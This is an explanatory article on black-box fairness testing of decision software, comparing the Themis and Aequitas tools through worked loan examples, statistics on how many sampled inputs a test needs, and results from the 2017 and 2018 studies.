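# Black-Box Fairness Testing: Themis, Aequitas and Symbolic Execution Compared with White-Box Methods

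## What a fairness test checks and what access it needs

Fairness testing is software testing that checks whether programs discriminate when they make decisions about people. Banks, employers and courts use such programs to grant loans, sort job applications and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these programs are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from past records, so there are no written rules to read for bias. A tester instead runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the decisions for people of different race, sex or age. Attributes like these, which should not affect the decision, are called *protected attributes*.

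Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, surveyed 100 papers on the subject and found that 89% appeared in 2019 or later. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in a paper also titled *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis, a tool that generates random applicants and measures how often changing their race or sex changes the decision. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, introduced Aequitas, which searches near discriminatory cases it has already found. SG, a tool from 2019, chooses inputs by working through the decision paths of a simple model that imitates the program. None of the three tools needs access to the program's internals.

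### A loan program with eight possible applicants

Take a loan program with three inputs: race (green or purple), savings (low or high) and district (north or south). It approves applicants with high savings, except purple applicants from the south. Race is the protected attribute.

Three attributes with two values each allow eight applicants, few enough to test them all. A *paired test* runs the program on two inputs that differ only in protected attributes and compares the outputs. The last column of the table gives the decision for the same applicant with the race switched and everything else unchanged.

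| Applicant | Race | Savings | District | Decision | Decision with race switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | low | north | deny | deny |
| 2 | purple | low | north | deny | deny |
| 3 | green | low | south | deny | deny |
| 4 | purple | low | south | deny | deny |
| 5 | green | high | north | approve | approve |
| 6 | purple | high | north | approve | approve |
| 7 | green | high | south | approve | deny |
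| 8 | purple | high | south | deny | approve |

The eight applicants form four pairs, and the program treats one pair, applicants 7 and 8, unequally. Both are *discriminatory instances*, meaning inputs whose decision changes when only their protected attributes change, so the rate is two of eight, or 25%. Applicant 7 counts even though she got her loan, because her race affected the decision. The program would have turned her down if she had been purple.

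Nobody can draw up such a table for a real system, because ten attributes with ten values each already give ten billion possible applicants. This is why the choice of inputs matters so much when testing with these tools.

### Individual and group discrimination

Mamman, Imam and colleagues (2023), in *Search-Based Fairness Testing*, give the usual definition of individual fairness, which is that two people who are similar, by some measure suited to the task, should get the same result. Choosing the measure is difficult. For example, it isn't obvious whether an applicant with slightly lower savings and a steadier job than another should count as similar. Paired tests avoid this problem by using the narrowest possible measure, which counts two applicants as similar only if they match in every unprotected attribute. The results for applicants 7 and 8 reveal *individual discrimination* in this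 narrow sense.

*Group discrimination* is a gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. The loan program approves two of the four green applicants (50%) and one of the four purple ones (25%), so it discriminates under both notions. A program can also discriminate under only one of them, because unequal treatment that favours one group can cancel unequal treatment that favours the other.

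*Themis* (Angell, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which describes the tool's second version, gives the example of a small loan program. The program approves green and orange applicants who earn more than $50,000, and applicants of other races unless they earn between $50,000 and $100,000. It therefore favors blue applicants over orange ones below $50,000, favors orange applicants over blue ones between $50,000 and $100,000, and approves everyone above $100,000. If the three income brackets are equally common, the program approves two-thirds of every race and the group gap is zero. Yet changing an applicant's race can reverse the decision in two of the three brackets, and Themis measured individual discrimination by race at 66.9%.

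The opposite mismatch arises when a tester counts actual customers instead of all possible ones. Galhotra and colleagues describe a program that considers only income and savings. If older customers have saved more, the program will approve more of them, creating a group gap by age even though no single decision depends on age.

In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 46% of papers cover individual fairness, 46% cover group fairness, and the rest cover both. But nearly all the tools that generate test inputs look for individual discrimination. Chen and colleagues explain that existing records are often enough to compute group rates but seldom contain two people who differ only in race, so testers have to make up the second person.

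Two tools from 2018 are called Aequitas, one on each side of this divide. The Aequitas of Udeshi and colleagues generates inputs, runs the model on them and collects discriminatory instances. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago. Its users upload data from a system, pick a reference group and receive a report that compares the other groups with it. Given the eight decisions in the table, with green applicants as the reference, the toolkit would report that purple applicants have half the approval rate of green applicants, well below the four-fifths threshold in a common rule of thumb. It would not run the loan program or match applicant 8 with applicant 7. Below, Aequitas always means the test generator.

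### Comparing two outputs instead of checking one

Most software tests need a *test oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is correct. For a loan program, the oracle would be a list of who ought to get a loan, but no such list exists or could exist for most made-up applicants. A paired test doesn't need an oracle because the two outputs should be equal, whatever the right answer is, so the tester only has to compare them. Software engineers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation and also use it outside fairness testing. For example, a program that computes sines must return the same value for *x* and for π − *x*, and a tester can check this without knowing any sines.

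Some group measures require data on actual outcomes. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates among people who turned out to be good borrowers, so the tester needs a record of who repaid.

Because paired tests don't use correct answers, they can't detect mistakes that affect both applicants equally. A program that denies everybody passes every paired test, as does one that makes the same mistake about green and purple applicants. When a pair fails, the test doesn't show which decision was wrong. Perhaps the bank should have approved applicant 8, or perhaps lending in the south is a bad risk and it should have denied applicant 7 as well.

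Requiring equal outputs is also too strict when the output is a number, such as a credit limit. Udeshi and colleagues let the user set a threshold and count an input as discriminatory only if the two outputs differ by more than that. The result therefore depends partly on how large a difference the user thinks matters.

Galhotra and colleagues call the discrimination that paired tests find *causal* because the tester changes one input, holds the others fixed, and attributes any difference in the output to that change. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, this inference is about as reliable as causal inference can be. But the term can be misleading, because the inference concerns only the program. An applicant's race may have affected where she lives, what school she went to and how much she has saved, and the paired test holds all of that constant. Counterfactual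 fairness, a stricter standard, requires changing these too, to the extent that race caused them. Chen and colleagues note that the tester must first know what causes what.

This difference can determine whether a test finds anything. In 2016, Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery excluded minority neighbourhoods in several American cities. Race was not one of its inputs, so a paired test could not have switched race. The software produced this result through *proxies*, other attributes that correlated with race.

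### What the tester can reach

A tester with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to how most people use a search engine or ChatGPT. Black-box access is enough to fill in the table above, and the tester does so in the same way whether the loan program is four lines of code or a neural network with a million parameters.

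*White-box access* is a less precise term. Chen and colleagues apply it to any method that uses the inner workings of the software or the data behind it, and by that definition 47% of the papers in their survey are white-box and 53% black-box. The term therefore covers access to at least three things: the model's internals, the training data and the training code. The internals include a neural network's weights, the activity of its neurons, and its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change of input would change the output fastest. The training data are the past records from which the model learned its rules. The training code prepares those records and sets the options for learning from them.

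A tester may have some of these kinds of access without the others. The survey classes one method as white-box even though it builds its test inputs from the training data and never examines the model's internals. Another method searches for fairer training settings. Its developers described parts of it as black-box, but Chen and colleagues class it as white-box because it needs the training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) instead reserve "white-box" for access to weights, activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further. They call access to training data and source code "outside-the-box". A claim that white-box testing beats black-box testing is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kinds of access the tester had.

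In the loan example, someone who can read the program's rules will spot the exception for purple southerners without running any tests. A neural network has no such rule to read, but its gradients can steer the search towards applicants whose decision is close to flipping. The training data might show that loan officers used to turn purple southerners down, or the training code might contain a cleaning step that removed the records of those who got loans and repaid them. A tester with black-box access can establish that applicants 7 and 8 get different answers but cannot tell which of these explanations is right. People disagree about how much of this material outside auditors should receive.

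### From the property to the repair

Published descriptions of the testing process differ in detail but agree on the order of steps. The tester first defines the property to test: which attributes should not affect which decision, and how much difference is tolerable. The tester must make these choices because no tool can supply them. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a program for recognising cats *should* discriminate between cats and dogs. In the example from Angell and colleagues, Themis flags a strong dependence on income, but most banks would want that dependence.

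Even black-box testing also requires an *input schema*, a list of the input attributes and the values each may take. An application form may be enough to write one. Themis accepts only categories, so ages and incomes must be entered as brackets. The schema determines which applicants can occur in a test. If it allows unrealistic applicants, such as ten-year-old borrowers, some tests will include them.

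The tester then generates inputs, and Themis, Aequitas and SG differ in how they do this. Running the pairs is more mechanical, but when there are several protected attributes, each input can belong to many pairs. With five races and two sexes, each made-up applicant has nine counterparts, and the tool may have to run all nine before it can conclude that none gets a different decision.

Themis lists the pairs that failed, so a developer can trace both runs through the code and see where they diverge. The percentages need as much scrutiny as the pairs, because tools do not all count the same thing. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a small neural network on a German credit dataset and classed all 200 applicants they analysed as discriminatory with respect to age and sex. Yet changing age and sex barely moved the network's output. For the average applicant, the lowest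 probability of a positive prediction was 94% of the highest. They interpret this as a disagreement between individual and group fairness.

Their formulas suggest that the 100% may reflect the network's uncertainty more than discrimination. The score behind it is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of the network's average prediction across all ages and sexes. This score exceeds their cut-off of 0.1 bits whenever the average is between roughly 1.3% and 98.7%. A network that ignored age and sex and gave every applicant a 50% chance would get the maximum score of one bit. A paired test on the final decisions would have distinguished uncertainty from discrimination.

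Few teams seem to work through these steps in order. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 practitioners on four AI projects at a South American software company. Their checks were mostly ad hoc, and practitioners complained that they lacked time and suitable tools. One company is weak evidence about an industry, but the complaint about tools is notable because Chen and colleagues listed 41 open-source ones.

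The last step is to repair the software and test it again. In the loan program, deleting the exception for purple applicants from the south makes all four pairs agree. A learned model has no such line to delete, so Udeshi and colleagues add the discriminatory inputs that Aequitas generated to the training set and retrain the model. This cut the share of discriminatory inputs by as much as 94% in some decision-tree models. Retraining requires the training data and a way to rerun the training, so a tester who found the fault with only black-box access will usually need someone with more access to fix it.

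## Estimating how often a protected attribute changes the decision: Themis

The table of eight applicants gave the loan program's exact discrimination rate because it included every possible applicant. Themis estimates that rate when there are too many possible applicants to list. It generates random applicants, runs the program on each one with different values of the protected attribute, and stops when the sample is large enough for the accuracy the user requested.

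### Group, causal and apparent scores

Galhotra and colleagues define their scores for programs whose inputs are all categorical and whose decision is either favourable or unfavourable. The *group discrimination score* is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of favourable decisions among the groups compared. If a program approves 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones, its group score for race is 42%. When the user names several protected attributes, each combination of values forms a group, so two races and two age brackets give four groups. Groups between the two extremes do not affect the score. Galhotra and colleagues mention the standard deviation of the rates as an alternative that would include them.

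The *causal discrimination score* is the share of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances. Angell and colleagues instead sort the inputs into classes whose members match in every unprotected attribute, and define the score as the share of classes that contain two different decisions. The two definitions give the same number because all the classes are the same size, and if a class contains both an approval and a denial, every member has a counterpart who got the opposite decision.

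A tester can also compute either score on part of the input space, such as a bank's own customers. Galhotra and colleagues call the result an *apparent* discrimination score, and it can differ widely from the score over all possible inputs.

A second loan program shows how much the group and causal scores can differ. Its only inputs are race and savings, and it approves green applicants with high savings and purple applicants with low savings.

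| Race | Savings | Decision | Decision with race switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | low | deny | approve |
| green | high | approve | deny |
| purple | low | approve | deny |
| purple | high | deny | approve |

The program's group score is 0 because it approves half of each race, but its causal score is 100% because switching race reverses all four decisions. A lender could also design a program to have a group score of 0. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a program approves the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants.

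With two races, both scores can be calculated from the same two quantities. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which only the green applicant gets the loan, and *b* the share in which only the purple applicant does. The causal score is *a* + *b*, and the group score is the difference between *a* and *b*. In the first loan program, *a* is 25% and *b* is zero, so both scores are 25%. In the second, *a* and *b* are both 50%, so the causal score is 100% and the group score is zero.

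It follows that with two groups the group score can't exceed the causal score. Galhotra and colleagues proved the same for any number of groups. One way to see it is to take the group with the highest approval rate, *A*, and the group with the lowest, *B*. Each contains exactly one applicant for every combination *u* of unprotected attributes, so we can match their members one to one. Write *S* = 1 for an approval and *S* = 0 for a denial, and let *N* be the number of combinations. Then

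group score = (1/*N*) · Σ [*S*(*A*, *u*) − *S*(*B*, *u*)] ≤ share of *u* with *S*(*A*, *u*) ≠ *S*(*B*, *u*) ≤ causal score.

A match adds nothing to the sum if both applicants get the same decision, and at most 1 if they get different decisions. Each match with different decisions also makes its class count towards the causal score.

This matching works only if all groups have the same mix of unprotected attributes. They do when the input space contains every possible applicant and each counts equally, which is how Themis draws its inputs. Groups of real customers seldom have the same mix. In the earlier example, the older customers had saved more.

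Equal weighting also makes both scores depend on how the user writes the schema. Suppose the bank splits "high" savings in the first loan program into three brackets, and the program treats all three alike. There are now eight pairs instead of four, and three of them are unequal, so the causal score rises from 25% to 37.5% even though the program treats every person as before. A finding that race matters for 13% of possible applicants therefore refers to 13% of the possible combinations of form entries, and the share of people affected may be much higher or lower.

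### How Themis estimates the causal score

The user gives Themis the program, its input schema, the protected attributes to test, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a random value for every attribute in the schema.
2. It runs the program on this applicant, unless its cache already holds the answer.
3. It works through the other combinations of protected values, leaving everything else unchanged. As soon as one of them gets a different decision, it counts the draw as discriminatory and skips the rest.
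4. It divides the number of discriminatory draws by the number of draws so far. The result, *p*, is its current estimate of the causal score.
5. After a minimum number of draws, it starts computing the margin of error around *p*. If this is smaller than the margin the user asked for, it stops and returns *p*. Otherwise it draws again, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose Themis tests whether race changes the first loan program's decisions, and it draws a purple applicant from the south with high savings. The program rejects her but approves her green counterpart, so the draw counts. The next draw is a green applicant with low savings. The program rejects both him and his counterpart, so this draw doesn't count, and the estimate is now 50%. With more draws, it will settle near 25%.

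Step 3 makes a fair program slower to test than an unfair one. Themis runs an input's counterparts until one gets a different decision, which may be the first, and has to run all of them if none does.

For the group score, Themis fixes one group at a time, fills in the other attributes at random and estimates that group's approval rate. It checks the margin of error for each group separately. The score is the difference between two estimates, so if each has a margin of five points, the score can be off by up to ten points.

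The cache helps because these tests overlap. Themis can reuse an applicant generated for the group score when it computes the causal score, and it can reuse a test for race when it tests race and age together. This reuse is safe only if the program always gives the same output for the same input.

### How many draws an estimate needs

The margin of error in step 5 comes from the formula that pollsters use:

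error = *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*)

Here *r* is the number of draws, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.576 for 99%. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues, in *Tandem-width Sequential Confidence Intervals for a Bernoulli Proportion*, rearrange the formula to give the sample size, *r* = *p*(1 − *p*) · (*z*/error)². For 99% confidence and a margin of error of 0.05, a rate of 50% requires 0.25 × (2.576/0.05)², or about 664 draws, while a rate of 2% requires about 52.

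| True share of discriminatory inputs | Draws for a margin of 5 points | Draws for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 664 | 16,600 |
| 10% | 239 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 52 | 1,300 |
| 0.04% | 1 | 27 |

The formula doesn't include the number of possible applicants, so a sample of 664 works as well for ten billion applicants as for ten thousand. This is the main attraction of random testing.

The low numbers at the bottom of the table are less useful than they look, because a margin of five points around a rate of 2% gives a range from below zero to 7%, which tells a bank very little. Measuring that 2% to within half a point would take about 5,200 draws. Yaacoub and colleagues suggest letting the margin depend on the estimate. A tester might accept a margin of ten points when the estimate lies between 10% and 90%, and otherwise keep sampling until the margin is one point.

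### What a clean random test can establish

The formula fails when Themis finds no discrimination. If *p* is zero, the computed error is also zero, regardless of the number of draws. Themis then stops at the minimum number of draws and reports a score of 0% with apparently perfect accuracy. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines the same formula as a source of error bars for tests of language models and calls this result "clearly not right". The formula is also inaccurate when the rate isn't zero. In the paper's simulations with samples of 100, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

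*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule to surgeons. After *n* patients without a given complication, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. By the same rule, if 300 draws produce no discriminatory inputs, the upper 95% limit on the rate of such inputs is about 1%.

The rule follows from the chance of *n* clean draws in a row, which is (1 − *q*)^*n* if the true rate is *q*. For a rate of 1% and 300 draws this is 4.9%, so a program with a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one discriminatory instance. A program with a rate of 0.1% would still produce 300 clean draws about three times in four. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the approximation as very accurate for large *n*. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the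 Wilson interval, another standard method, which gives a range of 0 to 1.3% after 300 clean draws.

Rates below 1% do occur. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, used a model's own decision trees to bound how many inputs it treats unfairly. For one model trained on credit data, with age as the protected attribute, the unfair share was about 0.04%, or four million out of ten billion possible applicants. At that rate, a test with 300 random draws would find no discrimination 89% of the time, and a tester would need about 7,500 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

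The minimum number of draws in step 5 is therefore essential. Yaacoub and colleagues point out that without one, a rule of this kind always stops after the first draw, when *p* can only be 0 or 1. A minimum reduces the problem without removing it. If the minimum is 100 and the true rate is 2%, about 13% of tests will see no discrimination in the first 100 draws and stop there. Yaacoub and colleagues instead decide when to stop by using an estimate that leans towards 50%:

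(discriminatory draws + √*r*/2) / (*r* + √*r*)

After 100 clean draws this equals 4.5%, so the computed error is no longer zero. With *z* at 2.576 and a margin of 0.05, a clean test would continue to 111 draws. Their full method usually needs somewhat more because it also accounts for repeated checks of the margin.

Repeated checking is a problem in its own right. The usual formula assumes that the tester chose the sample size in advance, whereas Themis checks after every draw and stops at the first success. Each check is another opportunity to stop on a misleading run of draws. If a single check goes wrong 1% of the time, two checks may go wrong up to 2% of the time, and Themis may make hundreds. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, criticise Themis for ignoring this, and for relying on an approximation that is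 exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws. Their own tool, VeriFair, uses a margin that holds whenever the sampling stops:

error = √([0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ *r* + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)] / *r*)

Here δ is the accepted chance of a wrong margin, so it is 0.01 for 99% confidence. A margin of five points then takes about 2,800 draws whatever the true rate is, four times the largest number that the simple formula requires. These draws take little time if the program answers in milliseconds. Using only inputs and outputs, VeriFair checked a fairness property of a neural network with 16 million parameters in 697 seconds, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of a wrong answer. However, the safer margin is too wide for rare events. After 300 draws in which the decision never changed, it still allows a rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. A tester who fixes the number of draws beforehand can lower that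 limit to 1%.

### Searching over sets of attributes

Users can tell Themis which attributes to test, or Themis can search for every set of attributes whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. A program with 13 attributes has 8,191 possible sets, and one with 20 has more than a million. Themis starts with single attributes and moves on to pairs, triples and so on. Whenever a set exceeds the threshold, Themis records it and skips all larger sets that contain it, which is called pruning.

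Pruning is safe because adding an attribute to a set never lowers either score, a property that Galhotra and colleagues call *monotonicity*. For the causal score, if changing an applicant's race reverses the decision, that applicant still counts when district is added to the set, because changing race alone is still allowed.

For the group score, adding an attribute splits each group into smaller ones. The original group's approval rate is an average of the rates in its parts, so at least one part has a rate as high or higher, and at least one has a rate as low or lower. The highest rate therefore can't fall and the lowest can't rise, so the gap between them can't shrink.

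In the first loan program, both scores for race alone were 25%. If district also counts as protected, there are four groups. The program approves half the applicants in three of them and none of the purple southerners, so the group score rises to 50%. The causal score also rises to 50%, because changing race, district or both can change the decision for every applicant with high savings. With a threshold of 40%, Themis would report race and district together but not race alone.

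Monotonicity also means a high score for a large set needs careful reading. With 40 countries and five races, every draw has 199 counterparts, and the draw counts as discriminatory if even one of them gets a different answer. The score is the same whether one counterpart or a hundred got a different answer.

### The 2017 results

Galhotra and colleagues first tried Themis on 20 instances of eight decision systems. Each instance was a system trained on one dataset with one set of options. Four of the systems (12 instances) came from research on avoiding discrimination by race or gender. The other four used standard machine-learning methods without that aim. The Census dataset describes 45,000 people, and the systems predicted whether each earned more than $50,000. The German Credit dataset classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks.

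| Instance | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree built to avoid gender discrimination, Census | gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| The same tree | race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes classifier built to avoid race discrimination, Census | gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression built to avoid race discrimination, Census | gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
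| Ordinary logistic regression, German Credit | gender | 3.94% | 2.41% |

The best-known result concerns the gender-aware decision tree. Its group score for gender was close to zero, but changing gender reversed the decision for 11.27% of possible people. If both scores are accurate, the tree favoured one gender in about 5.9% of pairs of people differing only in gender, and the other in about 5.4%. Its developers aimed to reduce group discrimination and, by the group score, succeeded.

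The same tree's causal score for race was 38.40%. UMass Amherst's *Testing Software for Fairness* (2018), a set of lecture slides, attributes this to the training against gender discrimination. This is plausible because an ordinary decision tree in the study scored only 0.05% for race, but the two trees may differ in other ways. Comparing the same tree with and without the gender constraint would show whether the constraint raised the score.

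In the last three rows of the table, the group score is higher than the causal score. The theorem rules this out for exact scores, but sampling error can explain it. All three differences are below two percentage points, and Galhotra and colleagues accepted a margin of error of five in the experiment for which they state their settings. Sampling error also tends to inflate group scores, because a group score is the highest of several estimates minus the lowest, which can't be negative. If a program approves exactly half of each of two groups and Themis draws 664 applicants from each, the group score will average about 2%, although the true gap is zero.

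Galhotra and colleagues also tested combinations of attributes. The gender-aware tree scored 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together, against 11.2% for gender alone. They take this as a sign that software can look fair overall while discriminating severely within subgroups. Software can do this, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the tree also scored about 36% for marital status alone and about 37% for race alone. Three separate effects could therefore produce most of the 77.2%.

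The highest score was 98.1%, for country of birth and race together. It came from system F, which seems to be the ordinary decision tree, judging by the order of the systems in UMass Amherst's slides. The score is hard to reconcile with that system's other results, in which race alone scored 0.05% and country of birth alone is missing from a list of attributes that scored at least 5%.

The conflict is visible in a grid of decisions for people who differ only in country and race, with a row for each country and a column for each of the five races in the Census data. If some column contains both decisions, changing country alone can change the decision for everyone in that column, which is a fifth of the grid. If the grid contains both decisions but no column does, changing race alone can change the decision for everyone. The joint score therefore can't exceed the race score plus five times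 the country score, or about 25% if country scored below 5%. Perhaps country alone scored much higher and the list omits it, or perhaps the numbers come from different versions of the system.

The last experiment measured how much pruning reduces the number of tests. With a threshold of 75%, 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the mean reduction was a factor of 2,849 for the group score and 148 for the causal score. A few very large reductions raise these averages. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to extremes, are 151 and 26.4.

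Pruning saves more when the threshold is lower, because more small sets exceed it. For the gender-aware tree on the credit data, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 cut the search from 3,413 tests to 10. Ten is suspiciously few, because so small a sample can meet a five-point margin at 99% confidence only if every draw gave the same result and made the formula's error estimate zero. Galhotra and colleagues proved that pruning also saves more on systems that discriminate more. It saves little on others, and for one Census instance it reduced the number of tests only from 235,625 to 200,528.

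## Searching near known cases: Aequitas and genetic search

Random testing measures how common discrimination is, but it finds few examples of it. If 0.4% of all possible applicants are discriminatory instances, a thousand random draws will find about four. A developer who wants to trace the fault or retrain the model may need thousands. Aequitas collects them by testing inputs close to the discriminatory instances it has already found.

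### Global search and local search

Aequitas begins with a *global search*, which draws random applicants and tries every combination of protected values on each, much as Themis does. Each discriminatory instance it finds becomes a *seed*, a starting point for finding more.

The *local search* takes each seed in turn, picks one unprotected attribute and changes its value by plus or minus 1. It tests the new applicant with every protected value, records her if she is a discriminatory instance, and then makes another change. Each change builds on the last, so the search moves away from the seed one step at a time.

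Udeshi and colleagues wrote three versions of the local search. The random version picks attributes and directions with equal probability throughout.

The semi-directed version also picks attributes at random, but it adjusts the direction of each step based on earlier results. For each attribute it stores a probability *v* of moving down, which starts at 0.5. It raises *v* by a fixed amount if a downward step produces a discriminatory instance or an upward step fails to produce one, and lowers *v* by the same amount otherwise.

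The fully directed version adjusts *v* in the same way and also adjusts *w*, the probability of picking each attribute. Every attribute starts with the same *w*. When changing an attribute produces a discriminatory instance, the search adds a fixed amount to that attribute's *w*, then divides every *w* by the new total so that they sum to 1. Otherwise, it leaves *w* unchanged.

An example loan program uses race, savings (brackets 0 to 9) and years in the current job (0 to 9). It adds three brackets to the savings of green applicants, then approves anyone whose resulting bracket is 7 or higher. Race therefore decides the outcome for applicants in savings brackets 4, 5 and 6, and years in the job never matter. Suppose the global search has found an applicant with savings of 6 and two years in her job. The table shows four steps of the fully directed search, with adjustments of 0.1 to make the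 changes visible.

| Step | Change | Savings, years | Discriminatory? | Chance of picking savings | Chance savings move down | Chance years move down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 6, 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | savings −1 | 5, 2 | yes | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | years +1 | 5, 3 | yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | savings +1 | 6, 3 | yes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | savings +1 | 7, 3 | no | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

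In step 1, the probability of picking savings rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and dividing by the new total of 1.1 gives 0.55. In step 4, the program approves both versions of the applicant, so upward steps in savings become less likely.

The search now continues from bracket 7, which is outside the discriminatory range. If it next changes the years from 3 to 4, that step also fails, and the search becomes less likely to increase years in later steps, even though years did not cause the failure.

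Step 2 shows the opposite error. Changing an attribute that doesn't affect the discrimination always turns one discriminatory instance into another, which counts as a success. The fully directed search will therefore tend to pick such attributes more and more often, and many of the cases it collects may differ only in irrelevant details.

Udeshi and colleagues used an adjustment of 0.001, so a direction must succeed 500 more times than it fails before the search always takes it. They warn that larger adjustments may keep the search from ever visiting some discriminatory regions, while very small ones make the directed versions behave like the random one. Users have to find a suitable value by experiment. The probabilities carry over from one seed to the next, which helps only if the discrimination follows a similar pattern around both.

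### When neighbours are also discriminatory

The argument for local search assumes *robustness*, which means that a small change in a model's input has little effect on its output. Suppose a program approves a green applicant and rejects an otherwise identical purple one. If both applicants' savings change by the same small amount, a robust model will probably make the same two decisions, so the new pair will also be discriminatory.

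Robustness isn't quite enough, though. Suppose a program computes a score from the unprotected attributes, adds *c* points for green applicants, and approves anyone with at least *t* points. Race decides the outcome when

*t* − *c* ≤ score before the bonus < *t*.

The discriminatory instances form a band *c* points wide, and a step stays inside the band only if it is small compared with *c*. In the example above, the band was three savings brackets wide and each step was one bracket. If the bonus were worth a tenth of a bracket, every step in savings would leave the band, no matter how smooth the model is. Local search therefore works best when the protected attribute has a large effect on the score.

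A step of 1 also means different things for different attributes, because Aequitas treats all inputs as numbers, including categories. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, write one person from a census dataset as 23, 1, 3, 7, for age, relationship, type of employer and occupation. Adding 1 to the age gives a very similar person, but adding 1 to the occupation gives someone in whichever job comes next in the list, and the model may treat the two jobs quite differently. Users can set the step size and the range of each attribute in Aequitas's configuration file, but changing the step size doesn't put occupations in a meaningful order.

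### Finding the first case

Local search can't start until the global search has found a seed. If a share *q* of all inputs is discriminatory, the formula for clean draws, (1 − *q*)^*n*, implies that a 99% chance of finding one requires

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 1%, this gives 459 draws. Udeshi and colleagues use a 1% share to illustrate their claim that the global search will find a discriminatory input with very high probability if one exists, but the claim depends heavily on that share. If 1 input in 100,000 is discriminatory, the search needs about 460,000 draws. Each draw requires at least two runs, one for each protected value, for a total of at least 920,000. These take about 15 minutes at a millisecond per run, and more than ten days if the tester has to use a website that answers once a second.

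Three of the six models in the 2018 experiment had estimated shares below 0.5%. At the lowest share, 0.33%, a 99% chance of finding a discriminatory input requires about 1,400 draws, which still takes little computation. Finding every kind of discrimination is harder when it occurs in several separate regions. Suppose one region covers 1% of the input space and another covers 0.001%. After 459 draws, Aequitas will almost certainly have a seed in the large region, but the chance of a seed in the small one is about 0.5%. The local search may then produce thousands of cases from the large region without reaching the small one, so a long list of failures is not evidence that the tester has found every kind of failure.

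### The 2018 experiment

Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on about 32,000 census records to predict income, the same task as in the Themis study. Gender was the only protected attribute. Five of the classifiers were ordinary models, including a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by drawing a boundary between them. The sixth was the Fair SVM, a variant designed for fairness.

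The next table gives each method's *hit rate*, the share of its generated inputs that are discriminatory instances. The last column gives a separate estimate of the share of discriminatory instances in the whole input space.

| Classifier | Random testing | Aequitas, random | Aequitas, semi-directed | Aequitas, fully directed | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.32% | 3.86% |
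| Ordinary SVM | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.57% | 1.22% | 0.33% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% | 0.39% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.31% | 21.72% | 34.98% | 8.84% |
| Decision tree | 0.49% | 2.33% | 2.89% | 6.65% | 0.48% |
| Ensemble of two models | 8.23% | 22.34% | 36.08% | 37.90% | 7.73% |

On average, the fully directed search produced 9.6 times as many discriminatory instances as random testing for the same number of inputs. Without the Fair SVM, which had a factor of 20.4, the average is about 7.5. For all six models, searching at random near seeds raised the hit rate by a larger factor than adjusting the probabilities did afterwards.

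Local search did poorly on the ordinary SVM, where at most 1.22% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory. This could be because the discriminatory inputs lie in a narrow band, or because the walks left the band early and never returned.

Aequitas also saved time, although how much depends on how fast each model runs. Collecting 10,000 discriminatory instances from the neural network took 208 seconds with the fully directed search and 6,157 seconds with random testing. For the ordinary SVM, the times were 2,190 and 7,160 seconds.

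These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one dataset and one protected attribute with two values, and Udeshi and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about other attributes. Still, the cases Aequitas reports meet the definition of a discriminatory instance, because Aequitas runs the program on both versions of each applicant before recording a case.

### Hit rate and prevalence

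An estimated 3.86% of all possible inputs to the Fair SVM were discriminatory instances, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.76% to 3.95%. This share, their *prevalence*, is the same quantity as the causal discrimination score that Themis estimates. The hit rate of 70.32% measures how successful the search was at finding such instances, so it doesn't show that the model discriminated against most people.

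When a tool draws its inputs uniformly at random, its hit rate equals the prevalence on average, which is why the random testing column in the table is so close to the last column. Aequitas deliberately draws from regions where it has already found discrimination, and the better it does this, the further its hit rate rises above the prevalence.

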